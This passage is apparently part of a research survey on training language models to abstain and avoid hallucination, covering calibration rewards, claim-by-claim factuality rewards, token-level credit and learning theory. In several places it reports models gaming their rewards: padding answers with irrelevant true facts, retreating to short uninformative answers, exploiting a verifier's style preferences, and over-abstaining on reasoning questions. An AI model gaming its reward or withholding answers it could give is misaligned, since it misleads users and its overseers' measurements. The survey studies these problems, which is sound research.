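*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *s*, the share of attempts that were right. It adds 1 − 2*s* to the ordinary ternary advantage of each abstention, so abstentions gain 0.33 when a third of the attempts are right and lose 1 when all of them are. Making the adjustment after scaling leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. When the researchers put the adjustment into the reward itself, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points.

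The evidence that TIAR improves on the plain ternary reward is weak. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 questions for 20 steps, which took 107 GPU-hours per model, and ran each experiment once. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, using a score that falls if a model abstains too rarely or too often. Llama trained with TIAR scored higher than Llama trained with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time. The abstract reports the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but in the results table TIAR led outright in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen.

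Another approach rewards abstention according to whether a question is labeled as answerable. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3B model on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems had no answer. On those, "I don't know" scores 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. On problems with an answer, "I don't know" scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0. This teaches the model to refuse defective questions more usefully but, like the mixture that Shi and colleagues used, gives it no reason to abstain when a question has an answer it doesn't know, such as the chemist's birthday.

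### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question in training and state how likely it is to be right, leaving the decision to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

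reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it states its true probability, which makes the second term zero. The remaining term, *p*², is largest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. For a birthday guess with a 10% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.01 if the model states 10% and −0.63 if it states 90%.

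The reward needs both correctness and the Brier score. A model rewarded only on the Brier score could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the reward measured only correctness, the stated confidence would not affect it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward on these questions and six other datasets. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

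| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Gap, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 53 | 53% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 37 | 54% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 3 | 56% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with hardly any loss of accuracy. Its answers were longer, at about 250 tokens instead of 92, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, the gap rose only to 9 points, while adding the analysis to the other model reduced its gap only from 37 points to 34.

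A gap of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, for a total of more than 100%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted users to choose their own threshold. They first tried the method from OpenAI's preprint, stating a random threshold in each prompt and setting the penalty to match, but the trained model's behavior changed little with the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero.

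They then had the model state a confidence and compared it with the user's threshold afterwards. To derive the reward, they scored an error −1, a right answer +1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which keeps the threshold at *t*, and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result, *c* − (*q* − *c*)², is the RLCR formula. RLCR therefore trains the model for a user whose tolerance for errors is unknown. A developer who expects most users to be very tolerant or very strict can give those thresholds more weight, which produces a different formula.

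Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model got 40% right, compared with 36% for a model trained on correctness alone. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, its stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the model trained on correctness and 71% for GPT-5. Chance would give 50%. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems, at 68%, but it received only a prompt asking for its confidence and no special training.

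Che and colleagues propose a similar fix for collapse, which is to make the model answer every time so that it can't default to refusing. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, the best average reward is *p*², where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model gains very little by raising its chance of getting a hard question right from 1% to 2%.

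With correctness counted twice, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. But a small trained classifier read the confidence from the network's internal activity, so this result doesn't show that the model would state the same confidence in words.

### A sense of its own knowledge, or a cue in the question?

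A model could do well in these experiments without being able to tell what it knows. If most of the training questions it gets wrong mention obscure people or ask for exact dates, it could learn to abstain on such questions. It would then refuse to give an obscure chemist's birthday even if it had learned the date.

Wei and colleagues argue that their model learned to recognise what it does and does not know. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 85% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time. But these questions were hard for every version of the model, so a model that had only learned to spot hard-looking questions would also have abstained on them.

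Tests on other kinds of questions are more informative, because a cue the model learned from the training questions may not work on them. Gao and colleagues trained Llama models on NaturalQuestions, and the models gave these percentages of right and wrong answers on four other tests.

| Test | Before training (right / wrong) | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72 / 27 | 61 / 6 | 68 / 9 |
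| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 56 / 44 | 39 / 4 | 58 / 10 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 82 / 18 | 72 / 10 | 80 / 11 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 64 / 34 | 53 / 19 | 63 / 26 |

On BioASQ, the ternary reward removed 40 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions. A model that abstained at random would have lost more right answers than wrong ones, so some of the model's ability to tell when it is likely to be right must have carried over to biomedicine. On ARC-Challenge, the ternary reward removed 8 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. That is still better than abstaining at random for a model that starts with 82% right, but it makes the model less useful. KARL lost far fewer right answers on both tests.

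Supervised fine-tuning produced the clearest case of a misleading cue. Llama trained with R-Tuning on the same data abstained on 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions. It got 84% of the rest right, compared with the 82% it would have got by answering everything, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to which questions it could answer. The same training worked better for Qwen, which answered 55% of the questions and got 96% of its answers right, up from 89%.

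The strongest evidence that something general carries over comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. The model could not have learned from this training which kinds of factual question to avoid. Yet its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 70% of comparisons, up from 56% before training.

The model was still far too confident, though. It got only 6% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 46 points, down from 82. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the paper's figures imply that it would still answer at least 40% of the questions wrongly. The results support the conclusion that a model can learn to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, and that some of that ability carries over to new subjects, but the confidence level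 below which it should abstain doesn't carry over reliably. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Wu and colleagues, who describe calibration as a skill that a model can learn independently of factual knowledge.

Training a model not to invent facts can also make it abstain on reasoning questions. Most BBH questions contain the information needed to answer them, so missing factual knowledge is seldom a reason to abstain. Yet after Llama was trained on factual questions with the ternary reward, its abstention rate on BBH rose from 2% to 28% and its accuracy fell by 11 points, so the training had suppressed some correct inferences. On GSM8K's school word problems, a more familiar kind of task, the same model abstained only 3% of the time and became slightly more accurate.

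## How can feedback improve the truth of long answers?

A biography or report makes many claims, but the usual training methods give the whole text a single score. If a biography contains eight true claims and two false ones, that score encourages or discourages all ten claims together. The false part can be very small. In *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 8B answered financial questions from supplied documents, and hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.8% of each response. Yet for 95% of questions, at least one of the model's eight responses contained a hallucination.

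### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Most methods start by having a language model split the text into small claims that can be true or false on their own. For example, "The chemist was born in Graz and studied in Vienna" becomes two claims. The instructions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* exclude opinions, advice and pure speculation, but a hedge such as "may be" doesn't always exempt a statement from checking. A search then retrieves documents that might be relevant to each claim, and another call to a language model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

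The last step combines the verdicts into a score. FActScore, a widely used test from 2023, checks biographies against Wikipedia. According to *Factuality on Demand* (2026), it reports the total number of facts and the share that are correct, which is the answer's precision. VeriScore, a later method, covers more subjects because it searches the web instead of Wikipedia.

Precision is a risky training target. The table compares the ten-claim biography with other answers the model could write, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. An all-or-nothing score is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 for any other.

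| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0 |
| Leaves out the two false claims | 8 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Says only that the person was a chemist | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Replaces the false claims with vague ones, such as "born in the nineteenth century" | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Says two things about the chemist and 18 about chemistry | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
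| Keeps both errors and adds ten easy facts about chemistry | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0 |

Leaving out the two false claims improves the answer. Being vague about the date is reasonable if the model doesn't know it, but the feedback also rewards vagueness when the model does know it. The one-claim answer and the lecture on chemistry both get perfect scores even though they are nearly useless.

Models do find these shortcuts. In early experiments at Meta for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

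### From preference pairs to online training

The first methods used claim scores to build preference pairs without human raters. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, generated ten short biographies for each of 355 well-known people and scored them automatically. For each of the 296 people in the training set, they paired every two biographies that had different scores, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They then used DPO to make the more accurate biography in each pair more likely. *FLAME* (2024) built pairs in the same way from 4,950 biographies. It also reported that ordinary post-training often adds false facts, partly because it trains the model on text containing unfamiliar information.

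These methods can accidentally train models to write shorter answers. Removing a false claim makes a biography more accurate but also shorter, so the preferred answer is usually the shorter one. When Chen and colleagues built their own DPO pairs, they accepted only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 10%.

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so it needs a fast scoring method. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs.

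### Rewarding relevance as well as precision

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to block the shortcuts. If an answer makes *T* claims and the judge finds support for *F* of them,

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

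The weights determine which shortcuts still raise the score. Suppose the biography without the two false claims wins its comparison and the lecture on chemistry loses. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the biography scores 8/9 + 0.1 = 0.99 and the lecture scores 20/21 = 0.95. If λ is also 0.1, the scores become 1.21 and 1.26, so the lecture scores higher.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic questions, using 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

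| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56% | 17.5 | 51% |
| DPO | 68% | 25.7 | 38% |
| GRPO, precision only | 70% | 30.0 | 44% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 75% | 38.3 | 37% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68% | 29.0 | 54% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67% | 32.8 | 52% |
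| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67% | 44.2 | 46% |

The model with the highest precision gave the answers GPT-4o judged worst, because they were padded with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance term fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone. The paper presents a three-part reward but uses λ = 0 for its main model, which removes the detail term.

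Precision on biographies rose from 26% to 47%, but the judge still found no support for more than half of the claims. All the measurements come from automatic judges. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing but relied on VeriScore for both. They did not have people check the results because of the cost, which an earlier study had put at $4 per response.

### Paying only for an answer without errors

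*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward, called a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier, Qwen3 32B, reads the whole response alongside excerpts from web pages. The response earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because the text doesn't have to be split into claims, the reward is two to four times faster to compute than VeriScore.

The researchers took questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected up to ten web pages for each one in advance. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained models with DPO and with VeriScore as a graded reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. WildHallucinations covers people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

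| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 48% | 55% |
| DPO | 67% | 40% | 53% |
| Graded reward | 52% | 30% | 42% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 46% | 29% | 54% |

Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. Each biography therefore had about 16 fewer false claims on average. This is the best evidence so far that feedback can make a long answer more selective.

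This comparison is weaker evidence that an all-or-nothing reward beats a graded one. The two rewards practically tied on WildHallucinations, and the large difference was on AlpacaEval. But the graded reward was VeriScore without the relevance term that had solved a similar problem for Chen and colleagues. The researchers didn't test the two complete recipes against each other.

Other versions of the reward show that a two-valued score isn't enough by itself. Answer quality still fell when the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5. When they used the same verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.

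### What an all-or-nothing reward encourages

A model can't raise an all-or-nothing reward by padding its answer. Adding ten easy facts to the original biography raises its precision from 80% to 90%, but the biography still contains two errors, so it scores 0. Small changes of style can't earn partial credit either.

But the same rule gives the model a stronger incentive to say less. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. Average precision is 90% at any length, but the chance of a perfect answer falls from 73% with three claims to 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. If a model writes eight answers of thirty claims each, there is about a 71% chance that all eight fail, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

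The KL penalty limits the damage. When β is small, the model that maximises reward minus the penalty almost never writes failing answers, and it keeps the passing answers in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes thirty claims 90% of the time and three claims 10% of the time. The optimised model would write the short version about 66% of the time, up from 10%, but would still write the long one about a third of the time.

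The same reasoning explains how a model trained with this reward learns to abstain on short questions, where "I don't know" and a right answer both earn 1. If the starting model is right 30% of the time, wrong 65% and abstains 5%, the optimised model is right 86% of the time and abstains 14%. If the starting model is wrong whenever it answers a question, the optimised model always abstains on it. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3 8B got 22% of the questions it attempted right before training. After training, it abstained on 55% of the questions and got 40% of the rest right.

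However, the reward is never higher for a right answer than for an abstention, or for a full biography than for one safe sentence. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the starting model, encourages it to answer and to write more. With a weaker penalty, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty. Their reward for long answers required every claim to have support, and subtracted up to 0.2 for answers that gave little information. On FActScore biographies, the share of Qwen3 4B's claims that were correct rose from 29% to 76%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The share of answers with no errors rose from 5% to 44%. Refusals may account for most of that second increase, because they count as answers with no errors and the trained models refused about 30% of these questions.

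### Specifying what the answer should contain

Training can also reward an answer for including the information it needs. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models each write a checklist of required and optional points for each of 4,000 training questions. A third model merged the lists. An answer's coverage score depends mainly on the required points, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3 4B. The last column shows the model's win rate in creative writing, which the training didn't target.

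| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| No unsupported sentence | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| The same, plus detail and relevance | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 21% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |
| Half support, 40% checklist, 10% relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |

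The mixed reward improved on the starting model in every column, but it gained only 6 points on unsupported sentences, compared with 20 for the strict reward. When only coverage was rewarded, the model wrote much more and did far less checking. A checklist that requires a birthday but doesn't supply it can make the model more likely to invent one. When the model had to write from memory, none of the rewards raised the share of error-free FActScore biographies much above zero.

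*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a factual checklist before training and adds separate scores for general quality, format and length. Checklists make the goal clearer, but a person or system has to correctly identify what belongs on them.

### Assigning credit within an answer

If the judge can identify which claims are false, training can discourage only the words that make them false. *BALTO* does this with reinforcement learning. A judge finds the claims in a response, checks them against a supplied document, and marks the smallest span responsible for each error. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, only "11.4%" may be wrong.

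Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. Tokens in supported claims split an equal total of positive credit, and all other tokens get 0. If a biography has 4 wrong tokens and 80 tokens in supported claims, each of the 80 gets +0.05, so the advantages sum to zero. A response with no errors produces no update, which removes the incentive to add safe facts. When Li and colleagues instead gave every supported token a fixed advantage of +1, the share of responses without hallucinations fell from 93% to 50% on their financial test.

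The next table gives more results from that test, with Qwen3 8B. Informativeness measures whether a response keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's response.

| Training | Responses without hallucinations | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | (reference) |
| One score: any errors or none | 90% | 39% |
| One score: share of correct claims | 92% | 51% |
| *BALTO* | 93% | 58% |
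| *BALTO*, penalising the whole false claim | 82% | 47% |
| *BALTO*, missing 20% of the wrong tokens | 88% | 56% |
| *BALTO*, marking 20% of the correct tokens as wrong | 77% | 43% |

All three main methods removed hallucinations about equally well on this test, so targeting the errors mainly helped preserve information, though much of it was still lost. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures into a combined score, with the untrained model's informativeness set at 100%. The untrained Qwen3 4B scored higher than every trained version on two of the three tests, including this one. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds missing information compared with false information.

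Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California did not use reinforcement learning in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. They used summaries with planted errors, such as "October" in place of "November", and a label for every token. They attached a small classifier partway through the network and trained it, together with a small set of added parameters, to predict which tokens were wrong. They then removed the classifier, merged the added parameters into the model and let it write normally. The model learns to recognise errors without practising writing the corrected text.

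The researchers tested this on 11 sets of documents unlike the training data. An automatic checker scored each summary from 0 to 1. The whole-summary version in the table uses the same method but has only one label per summary.

| Model | Token labels | Whole-summary labels | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
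| Gemma 3 4B | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.812 |

Token labels worked better than whole-summary labels for all three models. Brevity doesn't explain all of the gain, because Gemma's summaries were slightly longer than those of its supervised fine-tuned version and scored higher. The improvements over supervised fine-tuning were small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points out of 100. Qwen also improved on its starting score when Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so correct labels can't be the whole reason for its gain. Llama and Gemma scored much lower with random labels than with real ones.

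This method suits summaries and translations, where errors can be identified by checking against the source text. The experiments didn't include biographies written from memory. For those, a developer would need reliable labels for claims about the world, or a signal from the network's activity.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods depend on the judge, and an automatic judge can make mistakes, just as human raters do. When people checked 90 of *BALTO*'s judgements, the judge had caught 92% of the hallucinated claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinations, even though it had been given the relevant document.

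In the table above, false alarms, which mark correct tokens as wrong, did more damage than missing the same proportion of errors. They also add up in long answers scored all or nothing. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a flawless answer with thirty claims fails about 45% of the time.

*FARCA* (2026) tries to limit this damage by giving less weight to verdicts that seem unreliable. *Mask-DPO* (2025) used one judge to build its training data and added a second for testing, which made it easier to spot a model that had only learned to score well with the first. Neither method helps much if the evidence is missing.

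For obscure subjects, it often is. Suppose a search finds a page that gives the chemist's place of study but nothing about age or birth. The next table shows how two common rules treat four claims.

| Claim | Actually true? | Must have support | Must not be contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Vienna, as the page states | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Studied in Berlin | No | Fails | Fails |
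| Born about 1868, inferred from a doctorate at 26 in 1894 | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Born on 3 May 1868 in Graz, invented | No | Fails | Passes |

A rule that penalises unsupported claims would penalise both the sound inference and the invented birthday, while a rule that penalises only contradicted claims would let both through. The judge needs more evidence to tell them apart. It could check the inference by doing the same subtraction as the model, but only if the search had found the record of the doctorate.

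Chen and colleagues require claims to be supported, while *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* looks for contradictions and instructs its verifier to accept "reasonable inferences". It also excludes any training question for which the researchers found fewer than three documents. This makes the reward more reliable but leaves out many of the subjects on which a model is most likely to invent things.

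Judging the reasoning as well as the answer can create more false alarms. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, reward a correct final answer and each sentence of reasoning that the evidence supports. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning, results improved on questions about a supplied document but worsened on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions. They suggest that the judge may have treated tentative steps as false claims, including steps the model later corrected.

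These studies don't report how many true inferences their rewards removed. The closest evidence comes from general reasoning tests. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 8B's score on BBH rose from 62% to 66%, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 61% to 59%. That fall is much smaller than Llama's 11-point drop after training with the ternary reward on factual questions. But BBH seldom depends on factual knowledge, so these scores can't show whether a model has stopped making sound inferences about people and events that few documents describe.

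## Do confabulation and useful inference come from the same process?

Confabulation and useful inference come from the same process in at least some cases. A model can learn a sensible link and a senseless one from the same kind of training data, then apply either to people it knows little about. Theorems about learning from examples also show that a model trained only on valid statements usually can't learn to produce every valid statement without risking false ones. This doesn't mean that reducing hallucinations must also reduce useful inference. When researchers tested this on creative tasks, the effect depended on the method used to reduce hallucinations.

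### True and false links learned in the same way

If a model has learned that Raul lives in Paris, it may conclude that Raul speaks French, even if that wasn't in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model connects facts from its training that don't appear in the prompt. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether the same ability leads models to false conclusions, for example about which programming language Raul uses.

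The researchers fine-tuned five models on 100 invented people in five groups of 20. In one test, everyone in a group was born in the same country and used the same programming language. Typical training sentences were "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". The training data gave the country of birth for all 100 people but the programming language for only 20, four from each group. The researchers then asked the models which programming languages the other 80 used. Further tests paired cities with the languages people speak there, cities with wrong languages (Paris with Mandarin), professions with disliked colours, and sports with music.

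For each question, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them. In the programming test, the candidates were the five countries and the five programming languages. The researchers recorded the rank of the answer that fitted the pattern, counting from 0, so a mean rank of 0 means the model always put that answer first. A model that always ranked the languages above the countries, but ordered the languages at random, would average 2.

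| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

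All five models got the real link almost perfectly right. They also learned most of the invented links from four examples each, with 17 of the 20 results better than chance. Llama 3 8B, for instance, had a mean rank of 0.77 on the link between country and programming language.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The models already knew from pretraining that people in Paris speak French, so they may have used old knowledge for the real link and a newly learned association for the others. The researchers also tried six learning rates for each test and reported the one that gave the lowest rank. The results therefore show what models can learn from such data, but ordinary fine-tuning may teach it less strongly.

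The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Mean ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with an average of 4.5 for random guessing among the ten sports.

### Why training fills the gap

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny network with a single attention layer, where they could work out what training does. Such a layer uses two matrices, or grids of numbers, to turn its input into a prediction. Theorists often merge the two into one, which doesn't change what the network can represent, but here it changed what the network learned. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices extended the link to new people.

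Many parameter settings fit the same training data, and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that reduces the training loss) tends towards some of them more than others. With one merged matrix, it tends towards a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two matrices, it tends towards a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the product.

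A simplified example shows the difference. The training data include the facts that Ana was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly, and that Ben was born in Brazil, but not what Ben codes in.

| | Born in Brazil | Codes in Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap with 0 gives a Frobenius norm of 1.73, and filling it with 1 gives 2, so a network that keeps this norm small fills the gap with 0. The nuclear norm is smaller with a 1. With a 0, the two rows differ and the grid needs two patterns, with strengths of 1.62 and 0.62, which add up to a nuclear norm of 2.24. With a 1, the rows are identical and one pattern of strength 2 is enough. A network that keeps the nuclear norm small therefore fills the gap with 1, which means it infers that Ben codes in Assembly.

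The calculation does not depend on what the columns mean, so the numbers would be the same if the columns were "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". The theorem also explains why so few examples are enough. It guarantees that the expected answer leads every other answer by at least √(*a*/*b*), up to a maximum of 1, where *a* is the number of people in a group with both facts in the training data and *b* is the number with only one. A lead of 1 is the lead that training requires for facts in the training data. With 4 people who have both facts and 16 who have only one, the guaranteed lead is half that size.

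The proof covers one layer with a simplified form of attention. It is a plausible explanation of what happens in a model with dozens of layers, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens there.

### Was the model wrong?

The conclusion about Ben may not be a hallucination, because the models may have reasoned correctly from bad evidence. Every person in the training data who was born in Brazil and had a known programming language used Assembly, so someone who knew nothing else would also bet on Assembly for the next person. Daniel Gray doesn't exist, so no outside fact makes the answer false, and "Assembly" is counted as correct in the experiment.

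The objection has some force, but it supports the idea of a shared process. If the same kind of induction produces "French" from good evidence and "Assembly" from bad evidence, then training that weakened induction would put both at risk. The objection is stronger against the word "hallucination" in the paper's title. A model that invents a chemist's birthday usually hasn't seen four similar chemists born on 3 May. The experiment therefore shows that models overextend a link they have seen, which is only one way to arrive at a false statement. It is less informative about how they fill a gap when they have almost no evidence, or about how learning new facts damages old ones, which Kaplan and colleagues studied.

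The models' pretraining data would also have included plenty of Brazilians who program in Python, which is some evidence against the invented link. A person with that background would probably treat four Assembly programmers as a coincidence. Qwen2 scored poorly on two of the invented links, possibly because its earlier knowledge interfered, but it learned the link between sport and music easily, and the experiment doesn't explain the difference.

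### Truth depends on the world

Even a perfect view of the process wouldn't always separate true answers from false ones. Suppose a model has learned that chemists in the 1890s usually received their doctorates at about 26. Asked when two obscure chemists with 1894 doctorates were born, it makes the same inference for both and answers "about 1868." The answer is right for one, who was born in 1868, but wrong for the other, who was born in 1853 and worked as a pharmacist before receiving a doctorate at 41.

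One guess is right and the other wrong because the chemists' lives differed. If no text the model has seen mentions the second chemist's late start, no measurement of the network's activity can reveal the error. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, so truth can't be a property of the pattern of activity that produced the statement.

The process behind a guess still gives some indication of whether it is true. "About 1868" rests on a regularity that holds for most chemists of the time, while "3 May 1868" rests on no evidence about the day. A developer could try to train a model to give the first kind of answer and withhold the second. Such a model would be right more often, though still wrong about the chemist who started late. Training can therefore aim for well-supported claims, most of which will be true.

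### Staying valid and covering everything

A separate line of research studies the problem without any assumptions about neural networks. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time, so that each string eventually appears. After every step, the generator must produce a valid string that it hasn't been shown, and it is never told whether it was right. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of errors.

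Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that naming the language is impossible for most lists. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how the algorithm avoids naming it. The algorithm arranges candidates that fit the examples in a chain, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from a narrow one far along the chain. Once the true language is in the chain, every later candidate is a subset of it, so any string from a later candidate belongs to the true language. However, the output may come from a smaller and smaller part of the language.

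Whole numbers can represent statements. In world 1, only powers of ten, such as 1, 10 and 100, are valid. World 2 adds 2 to the powers of ten, world 3 adds 2 and 3, and so on without end. In a final world, every whole number is valid. A generator that only produces new powers of ten never makes an error in any of these worlds, but in the final world it misses almost all the valid numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most lists of languages it can't. In the number example, the adversary can use the strategy that defeated Karbasi and colleagues' hallucination detectors. It shows only powers of ten until the generator restricts itself to them, which the generator must do in case this is world 1. The adversary then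 reveals 2 and waits for the generator to restrict itself again, then reveals 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so this is the final world, but the generator never settles on the full range.

The general proof works by contradiction. If a generator's possible outputs eventually matched the language exactly, an algorithm could identify the language by checking which strings the generator can produce and comparing them with the candidates. Gold and Angluin showed that this is impossible for most lists of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the result for any generator that writes one token at a time, including current language models, whether the training examples are random or chosen by an adversary.

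Under this theorem's strict standard, a generator fails if it could produce even one invalid string, however improbable. Ordinary language models give every token a nonzero probability, so unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones, they fail however rarely they are wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how often a model has to be wrong.

### How much can an error-free generator cover?

The conflict is much milder if the goal is to cover a large share of the language instead of all of it. Researchers list the valid strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the list, counted from the beginning, the generator eventually produces. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes how the guaranteed share rose from one eighth to one half, which is the best possible because the adversary can always reveal the other half first.

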